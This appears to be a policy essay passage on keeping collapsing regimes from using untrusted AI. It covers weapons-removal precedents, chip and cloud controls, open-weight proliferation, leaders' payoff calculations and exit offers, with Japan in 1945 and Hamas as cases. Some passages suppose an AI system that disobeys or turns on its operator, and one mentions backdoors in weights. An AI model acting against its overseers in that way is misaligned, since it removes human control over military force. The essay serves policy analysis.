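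But Assad had not declared everything. In April 2017 his air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. OPCW inspectors spent a decade asking about gaps in his declaration and got few satisfactory answers. His forces also dropped barrels of chlorine, which Syria could keep under the deal because it needed chlorine to purify water.

After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back. By April 2025 the inspectors suspected that more than 100 sites had been connected with chemical weapons, several times as many as Assad had declared. They have since visited suspected sites, collected documents and interviewed people who worked on the programme. Syria did not begin to destroy what remained until September 2026.

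The deal still took 1,300 tonnes of chemicals away from a desperate ruler. But he agreed to it under threat, gave up what outsiders already knew about or could easily find, and kept some of the rest.

### What made removal work

Outsiders were most successful at removing weapons material when they knew where it was, they could fly it out, the government wanted to be rid of it, and somebody could pay at once. Kazakhstan met the first three conditions, and Washington improvised the funding. The kind of material mattered in Libya, where nuclear equipment left by air within weeks but the mustard agent had to wait for a specialised plant.

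Past efforts to secure weapons after a regime fell depended most on the new government's consent. Kazakhstan offered its uranium, and post-Soviet Russia let Americans into its weapons stores. Libya's and Syria's new governments opened sites that their predecessors had hidden. None of these governments was planning to use the weapons to stay in power. A leader tempted by an untrusted AI is likely to behave more like Assad, who hid chemical weapons sites, and an AI system is much easier to hide than a nerve agent.

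### What outsiders could take away

The leader of a collapsing regime who wants to use an AI system against his enemies needs a trained model, chips to run it on, and people who can connect it to his forces. He can own the chips or rent them through the cloud.

| What he needs | Can outsiders find it? | Can anyone take it back or switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large legal orders, yes; smuggled chips, rarely | Only by seizing them, unless the maker built in a remote lock |
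| Data centres | Large ones, by satellite; a server room, probably not | Whoever controls the site or its electricity |
| Cloud accounts | Yes, if the provider knows who the customer really is | The provider, within minutes |
| Closed model weights | Yes, while they stay with the developer | The developer can close his account, but nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Open weights he has already copied | No | Nobody |
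| Skilled people | Usually | Nobody, though others can offer them a way out |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the most detailed proposal for applying weapons controls to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that superpowers can deter one another, but that terrorists and small pariah states are too unpredictable to deter, so other governments should limit what these actors can do. They compare chips with enriched uranium because both are physical and hard to make, and the quantity matters.

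The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips mainly to slow China. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including those under American arms embargoes. These embargoes cover many of the regimes most likely to collapse. Enforcement is weak. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

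Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to apply for a licence that names the chips and their recipient, and buyers to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Software on each chip could estimate its country from how long signals take to reach known landmarks, and shut the chip down if it had crossed a border. Chips might also need regular electronic permission to keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that these measures would reduce smuggling but not end it.

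A remote lock would solve the problem Libya's inspectors had, because the maker could disable chips without reaching the depot. But it would work only on chips that had the lock before the leader became desperate, since he could refuse an update that added it. Governments that weren't desperate would also hesitate to run their armies on chips that a foreign company could switch off.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the computing power used to train a model correlates strongly with its performance. Restricting chips is therefore a good way to keep a country from developing its own advanced AI, but a losing leader only has to run a model that somebody else trained. To use invented figures, if he wanted to run 1,000 copies of a system at once and a server with eight chips could run 50, he would need 160 chips, which a smuggler could bring in a single truck. Denying him chips would do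 more to limit how much of his army and government he could hand to AI than to stop him altogether.

Renting computing power from a cloud provider leaves a leader far more exposed than owning the hardware, because the provider can cut him off without his consent if it knows he is the customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not made the rule final. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to make similar checks before they give anyone access to dangerous capabilities.

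A company can withdraw services from a military unit, as Microsoft did in 2025. That August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, but the newspaper reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. A regime that expects sanctions could also move its data in advance, or rent from a provider in a friendly country. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military knowledge, so an American suspension might just send the leader to another supplier.

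Suddenly cutting off a regime's AI system could kill people if it already runs part of the electricity grid or the air defences. Before closing the account, a provider should find out what depends on it, and warn hospitals and utilities if it can do so without alerting the leader.

A developer that keeps its weights secret can refuse to serve a regime, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in countries like Iran and North Korea. But weights can be stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can protect them from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not from the most capable states without crippling their own research. A collapsing regime may not be able to steal the weights itself, but a patron with a strong intelligence service could steal them and give it a copy.

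Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not this is true, so that thieves hesitate to use the stolen weights. This would deter a secure ruler much more than a desperate one with no exit, who by the earlier calculation would accept even a system he thought had an 80% chance of turning on him.

GAO's audit suggests spending money on the few people who matter rather than on everyone with a science degree. Here, those are the engineers who can get a large model running and connect it to weapons. Amnesty and refuge can reach them once a crisis has begun, but jobs have to come earlier. Kazakhstan's plant and Russia's laboratories had stopped paying their staff well before any uranium or secrets went missing, so unpaid wages at a government's computing centres would be a useful warning.

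AI engineers should be easier to place in civilian work than bomb designers were, because companies want their skills. They are also easier to replace, since foreign contractors can do much of the work remotely and AI systems can increasingly do some of it. Wars can also spread skills. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones.

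### How long open weights leave

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later decision can undo that. Hendrycks and colleagues call such weights "irreversibly proliferated". Ordinary businesses and universities use open weights every day, so removing them from a country, like removing chlorine, would do a lot of harm.

So denying a regime closed models helps only until open ones catch up. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a combined index of benchmark scores, it estimated that open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. The lag varies from release to release, so the three-month figure may already be out of date. It may also be too short, because benchmarks are a poor guide to long, messy tasks such as running a ministry,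 and because developers sometimes finish their best systems long before they sell them.

If the first closed system good enough to raise a losing leader's chance of winning from 5% to 30% appeared in January, he could download a similar one in April on the shorter estimate, or the following January on the longer one. Removing the uranium from Kazakhstan took fourteen months from the first approach, and removing Syria's declared chemicals took nine. If outsiders start work only when the closed system appears, then on the shorter estimate he will be able to download a similar one before they finish.

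After that, denying a regime advanced AI depends on keeping chips and people from it, and chips are becoming less of an obstacle too. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. A small model would help a regime more slowly than a room full of servers would, but an embargo could not keep gaming cards out.

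Governments could lengthen the gap by agreeing to ban the release of weights of models above a certain level of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a limit for models as good as expert virologists, along the lines of the treaty that bans biological weapons. They also hope that China would guard its chips out of self-interest, as Russia guarded its uranium. China's cooperation would matter even more for an agreement on weights, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Governments would find it harder to agree on a limit for military planning or administration than for virology, because those abilities are useful to almost every government and business.

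### Denial that hastens the gamble

A leader whose AI is cut off learns what other governments think of his chances. If he sees the cut-off coming, he may use the system while he still has it.

In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which cut off most of its oil. Japanese leaders calculated that their reserves would last at most two years and that their chances would worsen every month, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. The freeze was a response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina, and Japan might have gone to war anyway, but the shrinking reserves gave its commanders a reason not to wait. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same temptation among rivals in AI, who may "act before their window closes". Their examples include the American debate in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

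The earlier figures can show how a deadline changes a losing leader's choice. Power is worth 100 to him. If he fights on for six months with his own army, he has a 20% chance of winning, and if that fails he can still turn to the AI, which would then be worth 15 to him. Waiting is therefore worth 20 plus 80% of 15, or 32. Suppose that enlisting the AI now, while his army is mostly intact, would give him a 50% chance of winning if it obeyed. He thinks there is a 50% chance that it would obey, so enlisting it now is worth half of 50, or 25, and he waits.

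Suppose a foreign government announces that it will cut off his access in a month. Waiting is then worth only 20, so he enlists the AI at once, which the announcement was meant to prevent. If he also had an offer of exile that was worth 20 to him and would lapse only if he used the AI, waiting would be worth 20 plus 80% of 20, or 36. He would then wait despite the deadline.

A cut-off that takes effect without notice avoids this rush because he has no time to act. The safest denial is a general rule that was in place long before the crisis and applies to every country of a certain kind, because he can't infer anything about his own prospects from it. Outsiders should offer him an exit before they impose targeted measures, and they should avoid threatening a cut-off in the hope that he will bargain.

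A second problem is that the government about to lose may be in the right. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, with American help, in return for promises to respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. If AI suppliers cut off whichever side was collapsing, they would help aggressors defeat their victims. Suppliers could also use access as leverage. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate, and a commercial satellite company cut off Ukrainian users' access to images provided through an American government programme.

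Denying advanced AI only to governments that have committed mass killing would spare most victims of invasion, but it would miss a desperate democracy about to put an AI system it didn't trust in control of its missiles. Someone would also have to decide which governments to cut off. The Security Council could rule on some cases, but any permanent member could veto a measure against its client. Otherwise the decision falls to Washington, Beijing and a handful of companies, each with its own interests.

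Offering a lawful government a safer system may be a better way to keep it from using untrusted AI. Allies could supply a tested system that required human approval to use weapons, on condition that the government gave no other AI control of those weapons. But this would arm one side in a war, and the government's leaders would have to believe that the system hadn't been built to be loyal to its supplier. Their own engineers could check this if enough of them remained.

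## When no personal exit would be accepted

Some leaders would refuse to leave even if they fully trusted the promise of safe exile. The earlier examples put safe exile at 50 on a scale where staying in power is worth 100. A leader who regards exile as desertion might put it at 10. An AI system that gave him a 30% chance of winning and was certain to obey would be worth 30 to him, so he would choose it over even a fully guaranteed exile. If he thought the system had only a 50% chance of obeying and would otherwise turn on him, it would still be worth 15.

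If outsiders deny him the AI, fighting on is worth only 5 to him, so he should go if he thinks the promise is more than 50% reliable. (The leader who valued exile at 50 needed only 10%.) But even if he trusts the promise completely, as long as he believes the system would obey him, he will prefer to leave only if outsiders have a more than 80% chance of keeping it from him. If he values exile at less than 5, he will fight on whatever they do.

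### Why some leaders refuse

Some leaders put a cause above their lives. A leader who expects his followers to remember him as a martyr loses little by dying at his post. An AI system might appeal to him because it could carry on the war after his death, and in that case killing him wouldn't end the danger.

Others fear for their community more than for themselves. The leader of an ethnic minority may be able to fly to safety, but a million people can't come with him, and he may expect the victors to expel or massacre them. His concern could make him more careful with an untrusted AI than a selfish leader, who would enlist it if its chance of obeying were above one in six. If the minority's leader thinks an AI out of control would be worse for his people than losing the war, and puts that outcome at minus 20, he would enlist it only if it were more likely than not to obey. But if he already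 expects defeat to mean extermination, he has no such reason to hold back.

In a collective leadership, one leader's departure may change nothing, because the others appoint a successor. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to kill or capture the leaders of armed groups. Jenna Jordan examined 298 such attempts in *When Heads Roll* (2009) and found that older, larger and religious organisations were the most likely to survive. Iran's government also kept fighting in 2026 after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader.

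A leader may also want to leave but fear that his own side would kill him. Vincent Otti, Joseph Kony's deputy in the Lord's Resistance Army, favoured the Juba peace talks, and in October 2007 Kony had him killed. Someone in Otti's position needs a secret way out for himself and his family, or a deal that also satisfies the people who would otherwise kill him.

A whole government can also be desperate because it fears for its country. If ministers expect occupation, partition or famine, a personal exit for the president hardly matters to them, and a face-saving way to stop fighting helps only if the country survives.

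### How common such leaders are

Nobody has counted the leaders who would accept no personal exit. The datasets record how leaders left office and what happened to them next, but not the offers they turned down. A ruler who refused exile and died in his palace therefore looks the same in the data as one who was never offered it.

The data do suggest that many leaders act out of fear for themselves. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8% of leaders who lost office in a regular way, such as an election, then suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who lost it irregularly, usually by force. Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that these risks shape decisions about war. A leader who expects to leave through an election has little to gain from an international conflict and a lot to lose, while one who expects a coup or revolution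 has little to lose and may even gain, since a war lets him send likely plotters to the front. Idi Amin apparently invaded Tanzania in 1978 to escape a threat from his own army, and he went into exile when the invasion failed.

Debs and Goemans report that their model, in which leaders concede more when losing office would harm them less, correctly predicts which kinds of dictatorship get into wars. Leaders who use patriotic language can also be acting out of personal fear. According to Goemans, German and Russian leaders knew they were losing the First World War but kept fighting because of what they expected to happen to them afterwards.

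These findings are averages, and they would look much the same even if one leader in ten, or perhaps one in four, preferred death to exile. They also make it hard to tell a ruler's fear for himself from his fear for his class or faction, because a revolution threatens both. Goemans counts exile as a punishment alongside prison and death, and a proud ruler probably sees it the same way.

Less is known about rebels. Prorok found that a civil war is less likely to end in concessions when the leaders are responsible for it. This again points to personal motives, but it doesn't show how many of those leaders would have accepted safety abroad.

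### Japan in 1945

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy, and American bombers had burned dozens of its cities. Its army planned to meet an invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost main island, with everything it had left, hoping that heavy American losses would bring better terms. The whole government was gambling for resurrection. Decisions required agreement among six men: the prime minister, the foreign minister and the four heads of the army and navy. All six insisted that the imperial house must survive.

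The Allies had demanded unconditional surrender since 1943. Their Potsdam Declaration of 26 July 1945 offered Japan some reassurance, including an eventual end to the occupation and a government of its people's choosing, but it didn't mention the emperor. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had wanted it to allow for a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty, but his colleagues removed that provision.

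On 9 August, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima and hours after the Soviet Union attacked, the six men split evenly. Three would accept the declaration if the throne survived. The other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. Emperor Hirohito sided with the first three. The American reply made his authority "subject to" the Allied commander and left the form of government to the Japanese people. This implied that he would stay for the moment but guaranteed nothing beyond that. Hirohito accepted the reply on 14 August. That night a group of officers killed a general and occupied the palace grounds to try to stop his surrender broadcast. The war minister, Korechika Anami, refused to join them and killed himself the next morning.

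Nobody had offered the generals safety. The Allies hanged seven Japanese leaders in 1948, including Hideki Tojo, who had been prime minister for most of the war, while Hirohito reigned until 1989. The generals did care about their own fate. They wanted to be tried in Japanese courts, which would have treated them more gently than Allied ones, but they gave up that condition and held on to the one about the throne.

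Historians disagree about whether a clear promise to keep the emperor would have ended the war sooner. Gar Alperovitz, in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1995), argues that such a promise, together with the Soviet attack, would probably have made the bombs unnecessary. Stimson wrote after the war that the United States might have prolonged the fighting by delaying a statement of its position. Richard Frank disagrees in *Downfall* (1999), citing telegrams that the Americans intercepted. On 18 July Japan's ambassador in Moscow advised accepting unconditional surrender as long as the imperial house survived. Three days later the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, rejected the idea. If Togo, one of the most moderate of the six, refused those terms in July, the army was unlikely to accept them. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives the Soviet attack more weight than the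 bombs and thinks a promise would have strengthened those who wanted peace without producing an immediate surrender.

Frank seems to be right about July. By 10 August, though, keeping the throne was Japan's only remaining condition for surrender, and a vague answer about it was enough for Hirohito. Like an offer of exile to a leader, a promise about something a government values seems to have little effect until the hope of winning is gone.

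Unlike most collective leaderships, Japan's also had someone above it, Emperor Hirohito, who could break its deadlock. Keeping him on the throne helped the Allies too, since millions of soldiers across Asia laid down their arms on his order. If an AI system had commanded some of those forces, the order would have worked on them only if the system still obeyed him.

### The offers to Hamas

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led the attack of 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Early in the war that followed, mediators offered the group's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, a way out if he let Egypt negotiate for Hamas. He refused, telling them, "I'm not under siege, I'm on Palestinian soil," according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. He also reportedly hoped that Iran and its allies would join the war, so he may have thought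 he could still win.

In September 2024 Israel's hostage envoy publicly offered safe passage to Sinwar, his family and "whoever wants to join him", according to The New Arab's *Israel offers Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar 'safe passage' out of Gaza* (2024). Two Israeli news reports suggest he cared more about his own safety than he admitted. Ynet reported in August that he wanted protection from Israel, and Channel 12 reported in October that he had asked Qatari mediators about immunity, according to The Jewish Press' *Sinwar Said to have Resurfaced to Seek Guarantees for His Own Life* (2024). Both reports came from his enemy's side. Israeli troops killed him the week after the second.

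Israel's intelligence chief then offered safe passage to any Hamas members who gave up their weapons and the hostages. Khalil al-Hayya, Hamas's chief negotiator, rejected the offer and warned that the group could fight on for months or years. Yasser Arafat and his fighters had accepted a similar exit in 1982, when they agreed to leave Beirut for Tunisia. But a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima explains that they were leaving one foreign base for another and many Lebanese wanted them gone, whereas Hamas has deep roots in Gaza and was fighting for what it regards as its homeland.

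Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, repeated the offer to let Hamas leaders leave Gaza in March 2025. Hamas was willing to stop governing Gaza but called its weapons a "red line", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Netanyahu Offers Hamas Leaders Gaza Exit but Demands Group Disarm* (2025). President Trump's 20-point peace plan (text in Italian Chamber of Deputies, 2025) offered amnesty to Hamas members who gave up their weapons and safe passage to those who wanted to leave.

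The first test involved about 200 fighters who were still in tunnels under Rafah, behind Israeli lines, after the ceasefire of October 2025. Hamas officials said Israel wanted them to surrender, disarm and go into exile (Khayyal 2025, *Hamas weighs trading captives' remains for trapped fighters' safe passage*). Sources in The Media Line's *Hamas Fighters Trapped in Rafah Tunnels* thought the men might disarm but would not accept exile. No country would take them anyway, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu, Kushner strike deal to expel Hamas terrorists from Rafah*. By early December, Israel said it had killed about 40 of them, Cyprus Mail (2025) reported.

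Some of the leaders may have been willing to leave. All Israel News' *As second phase of Gaza peace deal moves forward* cites three Hamas sources who claimed that several senior figures in Gaza would leave, but Hamas leaders abroad denied this.

That December Khaled Meshaal, a Hamas leader abroad, rejected total disarmament but suggested freezing or storing the weapons, with mediators and Arab and Islamic countries as guarantors (Vanguard's *Israel says Hamas 'will be disarmed' after group proposes weapons freeze* (2025)). In April 2026 Hamas's armed wing still considered disarmament "collective suicide", according to Kurdistan24's *Hamas Rejects US-Backed Disarmament Proposal Amid Ceasefire Disputes*. Sources close to the talks said Hamas feared a security vacuum that would drive Palestinians out of Gaza.

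On 30 July 2026, Trump announced that Hamas had agreed to disarm in steps over seven to eight months (Axios' *Trump touts "historic" agreement to disarm Hamas, rebuild Gaza* (2026)). The roadmap Hamas accepted, which the Center for Israel Education (2026) published, deals mostly with Gaza's future and very little with the future of Hamas's leaders. A Palestinian committee would store the weapons, and none would go to Israel. Israeli troops would withdraw in phases, each starting only after the previous one was verified as complete, while an international force stood between the two sides. Rival militias would have to disarm too. The factions would sign an agreement against reprisals, police officers who failed vetting would keep their financial rights, and nobody would have to leave Gaza.

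Very little of this had happened by the end of November 2026. Netanyahu rejected the roadmap on 9 August and refused any withdrawal until Hamas had disarmed, Fortune (2026) reported, while Hamas said Israel should begin withdrawing first. On 10 November Netanyahu's office said that Hamas "has not surrendered a single weapon" (JNS, *Israel*, 2026). On 29 November Israel's security cabinet approved a trial deployment of the international force solely to disarm Hamas (Yeni Safak, *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must not distract from ceasefire*). The next day Hamas repeated its commitment to disarm (Magdy and Hadjicostis, *Hamas urges real ceasefire in Gaza and repeats commitment to disarm*, 2026).

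The roadmap's terms may not explain why Hamas accepted it. Hamas may have expected Israel to refuse, and it had lost most of its commanders, and Iran, its patron, was at war. Still, no leader had publicly accepted any of the offers made to individuals over nearly three years. The roadmap, the one plan Hamas did accept, promised Israeli withdrawal and let everyone stay.

### What can take the place of exile

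The simplest alternative to a personal exit is for the winning side to limit its war aims. In January 1991, before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove the regime as well. Iraq didn't use them, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Historians still argue about how much the warning contributed to Iraq's restraint. The same kind of warning might deter a leader from using untrusted AI, as long as he believes he will keep power if he leaves it switched off. But leaving Saddam in power also allowed his forces to kill tens of thousands of Shia and Kurds when they rose against him that spring.

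Limited aims help less in a civil war, where both sides have to live in one country afterwards. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended at the bargaining table, but only 20% of civil wars did. She attributes this to a commitment problem, since a rebel army that has handed in its weapons can't punish the government for cheating. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the fighters' goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed otherwise. Walter argues that a guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, be willing to use force, and show that it is willing.

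The claim of "always" is based on only a handful of settled wars, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last. But her explanation fits Gaza, where each side wants the other to take the first irreversible step. Under the roadmap, the international force has no policing role, so it may be too weak for either side to rely on.

Power-sharing gives the weaker side some means of protecting itself. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when the agreement divided power in more ways, such as seats in government, posts in the army, control of territory and shares of the country's wealth.

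A settlement can also give a threatened minority specific protections. The 1979 agreement that ended white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house of parliament for whites for at least seven years and restricted the seizure of their land. Ian Smith, who had led the white government, stayed in the country and sat in parliament. But a Commonwealth force monitored the ceasefire for only a few months. From 1983 the new government's soldiers killed thousands of civilians, most of them from the Ndebele minority, which had no reserved seats and no foreign protector.

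Such terms can succeed where exile fails. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, who values exile at 10, would place a value of 60 on a settlement that protected his people, and thinks there is a 60% chance it would be honored. The settlement is then worth 36 to him, more than the 30 he would expect even from an obedient AI.

### When only denial or force is left

These substitutes fail if the enemy intends to do what the leader fears, since it then has no reason to offer them. They also fail if the guarantor won't fight. Rwanda's 1993 peace agreement gave the rebels 40% of the soldiers and half the officers in a new army, along with posts in a shared government. Hutu extremists saw this as defeat and prepared to kill instead. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the genocide began in April 1994. After the killers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, the Security Council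 voted to cut the force to 270.

A guarantee can also come too late. The Security Council endorsed the force for Gaza in November 2025, and Israel approved the first trial deployment a year later. A government with chips and a downloaded model could probably hand control of its army to an AI system much sooner. Denial therefore has to be in place before the talks begin, particularly since cutting off supplies during them may push the leader to use what he has.

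Some leaders want things that nobody could grant, such as the destruction of another people, so no terms would satisfy them. If denial fails, the alternative is force, which suits some cases better than others. Killing one member of a collective leadership may change little, and killing a leader who has told his AI system to fight on may remove the only person able to stop it. Attacking a community that already fears extermination will seem to prove its leaders right. Attacking the data centre avoids some of these problems, but only if the attacker knows where the system runs and no copy is running elsewhere.

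A leader's followers may negotiate even when he won't. In October 2017, as the Islamic State was losing the Syrian city of Raqqa, a local deal let about 250 of its fighters and some 3,500 of their relatives leave in a convoy, according to the BBC. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the group's leader, stayed in hiding until American forces cornered him two years later and he blew himself up.
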